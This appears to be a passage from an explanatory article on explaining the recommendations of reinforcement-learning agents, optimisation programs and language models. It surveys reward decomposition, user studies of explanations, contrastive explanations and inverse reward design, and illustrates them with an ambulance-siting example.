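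Separate predictions can also expose a failure of learning. In a small grid world, an agent trained with the third method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its predictions showed that it expected to collect some gold as well as the treasure if it delayed. The method had learned the value of gold as if the agent would always pursue gold, and the value of treasure as if it would always pursue treasure, but the agent could not do both at once. The reward was sound, so changing it would have been the wrong fix.

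This kind of decomposition requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts and an agent trained to predict each part separately. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra training by running a trained agent forward in a simulator and adding up each type of reward. It uses language models to turn a user's question into a suitable analysis. In tests on a simulated set of water tanks, it matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. That figure doesn't measure whether the answers helped anyone understand the agent.

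### What people learn from explanations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decisions. They predicted each choice before seeing it.

One group saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each choice. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an agent's predictions. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

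Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. The bars seem to have helped people understand the objective, since 36 of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score had seen them. Eight people noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. Random attacks, which happened only during training, had taught the agent to predict these penalties.

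A better description didn't reliably lead to better predictions. In three of the 14 decisions, people who had seen both explanations predicted worst and those who had seen neither predicted best. Some complained that they had too much information to combine. Anyone using reward bars to explain a recommendation should therefore test the explanation on a new case.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify the objective itself. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. Then they showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

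| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video may have worked best because it showed what the agent did over time, whereas a single action can serve several goals. Even so, people often confused the agent that ate dots with the one that hunted ghosts. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only its rewards were negative.

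People were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were very confident after reading a description of the next action, they were right only 21% of the time. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't predict their accuracy either. The agents sometimes played badly and some participants found the task confusing, so clearer materials might produce better results. But a user's feeling that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that it is correct.

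Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the explanations people draw from saliency maps are often impossible to prove wrong. They recommend treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game. For instance, if a map suggests that an agent is avoiding a ghost, a researcher can move the ghost and see whether the agent changes course.

### Why A rather than B?

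The ambulance manager wanted to know why the program chose A rather than B. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation, and it depends on the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, "A is close to most patients" explains little if B is close to most of them too. The useful answer is that A reaches 20 more calls within 8 minutes than B.

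When a program plans many things at once, the comparison needs more care. If a city has 30 ambulances and the manager moves only one from A to B, the new plan may look bad because the program placed the other 29 to fit A. *OptiChat* (2025), a system that lets people question an optimisation program in ordinary language, handles "why not" questions by adding the user's choice as a requirement and solving the whole problem again. The manager can then compare the original plan with the best plan that uses B.

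This second solution also tests whether the first search worked. Adding a requirement can't improve on the best plan, so if the plan with B scores higher than the original under the same objective, the first search failed to find the best plan. If no plan can include B, a constraint rules it out, and changing the objective won't lead the program to recommend it.

*Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) uses such constraints to explain why a program's plan is better than the user's. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) adds a language model that explains the reasons in conversation. The model did better with a structured graph of the constraints than with the same constraints unstructured, especially when the explanation was long.

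Another way to explain a choice is to find the smallest change that would reverse it. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) searches for the nearest situation in which the user's alternative would score better on the objective than the recommendation. For the ambulance, B would overtake A if 21 of its 30 slower calls took 8 minutes instead of 10. This also gives the manager a new case to test. Sometimes no such situation exists, because the alternative is worse in every case.

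Contrastive explanations may help people make better decisions on their own. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to recommend exercises. Some received all the reasons for the AI's choice. Others were told only how that choice differed from the one a typical person would probably make. The contrastive explanations improved people's own skill more, without making their decisions less accurate, though the experiment measured only short-term learning.

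*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations of an agent's policy to short contrasts, and that the complete explanations never worked worse when they were a reasonable size. The ambulance manager could easily read the full list of travel times, but with 30 ambulances and thousands of calls, a short comparison would probably be more useful.

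### What the designers meant

The checks so far can show that the 8-minute target caused the recommendation, but not whether the city's planners would accept the half-hour waits that come with it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer intended, rather than as a complete statement of it. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind:

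P(written reward, given the intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the intended reward an agent would earn on average in those situations if it followed the written reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how reliable we assume the designer is. A program can then work backwards from the written reward to estimate how likely each possible intention is.

Suppose the planners had tested the 8-minute target only on sites where late calls took 9 or 10 minutes. They might have meant "reach as many calls as possible within 8 minutes", with or without a limit on very long waits. Both goals would have led to the same choices in their tests, so the written target is equally good evidence for either. Site A is the first case in which the two goals lead to different choices.

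Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot. Its designer wanted it to reach a target and stay off the grass, and wrote a reward for maps that contained only dirt, grass and targets. The researchers then added lava. One robot followed the written reward literally and often drove into the lava. Another considered all the rewards that would have worked equally well on the original maps, including some that heavily penalized lava. It planned for the worst of these and usually avoided the lava.

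This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiment used simple maps and simulated designers, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a reward written by a real person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask its designer questions.

Several recent systems ask people what they want. *CRED* (2026) infers a reward from people's preferences between robot behaviours. In a study with 25 participants, the inferred rewards for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct one, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. But the participants' instructions defined the correct reward, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people who are unsure what they want. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot tells people which features its reward may have wrong, so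 that they can focus their corrections on those. The ambulance planners could similarly say whether they would accept ten half-hour waits in return for reaching 20 more calls within 8 minutes.

### Closed systems and language models

A city that buys its planning program from a company may not be able to see or change the objective, but the manager can still change the travel times and see whether the recommendation changes. If the program recommends A when B's slower calls take 9 minutes but switches to B when they take 8, an 8-minute target is a good explanation. Other objectives could still fit the same choices, so the manager should keep testing cases where the likely objectives would lead to different recommendations.

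With a language model, the manager can change the goal in the prompt. One version might ask for the site that reaches the most calls within 8 minutes, and another for the site with the lowest mean response time. The same prompt can produce different answers, so each version needs many runs, as the crisis games did.

The manager should also try several wordings of each goal. If rewording the request for the lowest mean time changes the answer as much as switching to the 8-minute target does, the goal alone can't explain the result. The order and names of the sites could also matter, so the manager should vary each separately. Once the separate effects are clear, the manager can test combinations to see whether one factor matters only when another is present, as in the crisis experiment that League and Dawson propose.

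League and Dawson point out that more runs won't reveal a bias that the model has every time. They recommend trying different models, versions and system prompts, and comparing the answers with a calculated best choice where one exists. In the ambulance example, the best choice can be calculated for each goal. If a model recommends A when the prompt asks for the lowest mean time, it has either miscalculated or based its choice on something else. To find out which, the manager could put the two means, 8.4 and 7.2, in the prompt and see whether the model still chooses A.

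### Choosing the remedy

If the target caused the recommendation, the city still has to decide whether the target is right. Suppose the new ambulance will answer only cardiac arrests, and local records show that patients almost never survive if help takes longer than 8 minutes. A 30-minute wait is then little worse than a 10-minute one, and A would save more lives. The manager had missed this, so the city should keep the recommendation and explain why.

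If the ambulance will answer all kinds of emergencies, half-hour waits could do much more harm than 10-minute ones. The objective would then be wrong, and the city should change it, as researchers did when they made a health programme's risk score predict illness instead of cost. The new objective needs the same checks. For example, the city might switch to minimizing the mean response time and consider a third site, from which the ambulance would reach 99 calls in 5 minutes and one in two hours. The mean would be 6.15 minutes, so the program would choose this site over B. A limit on the longest wait would prevent this.

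If the closed bridge caused the recommendation, the city should correct the travel times and keep the objective. Switching the objective to the mean time would also make the program recommend B, and the manager might think the problem was solved. But the wrong travel times would remain and could distort later decisions.
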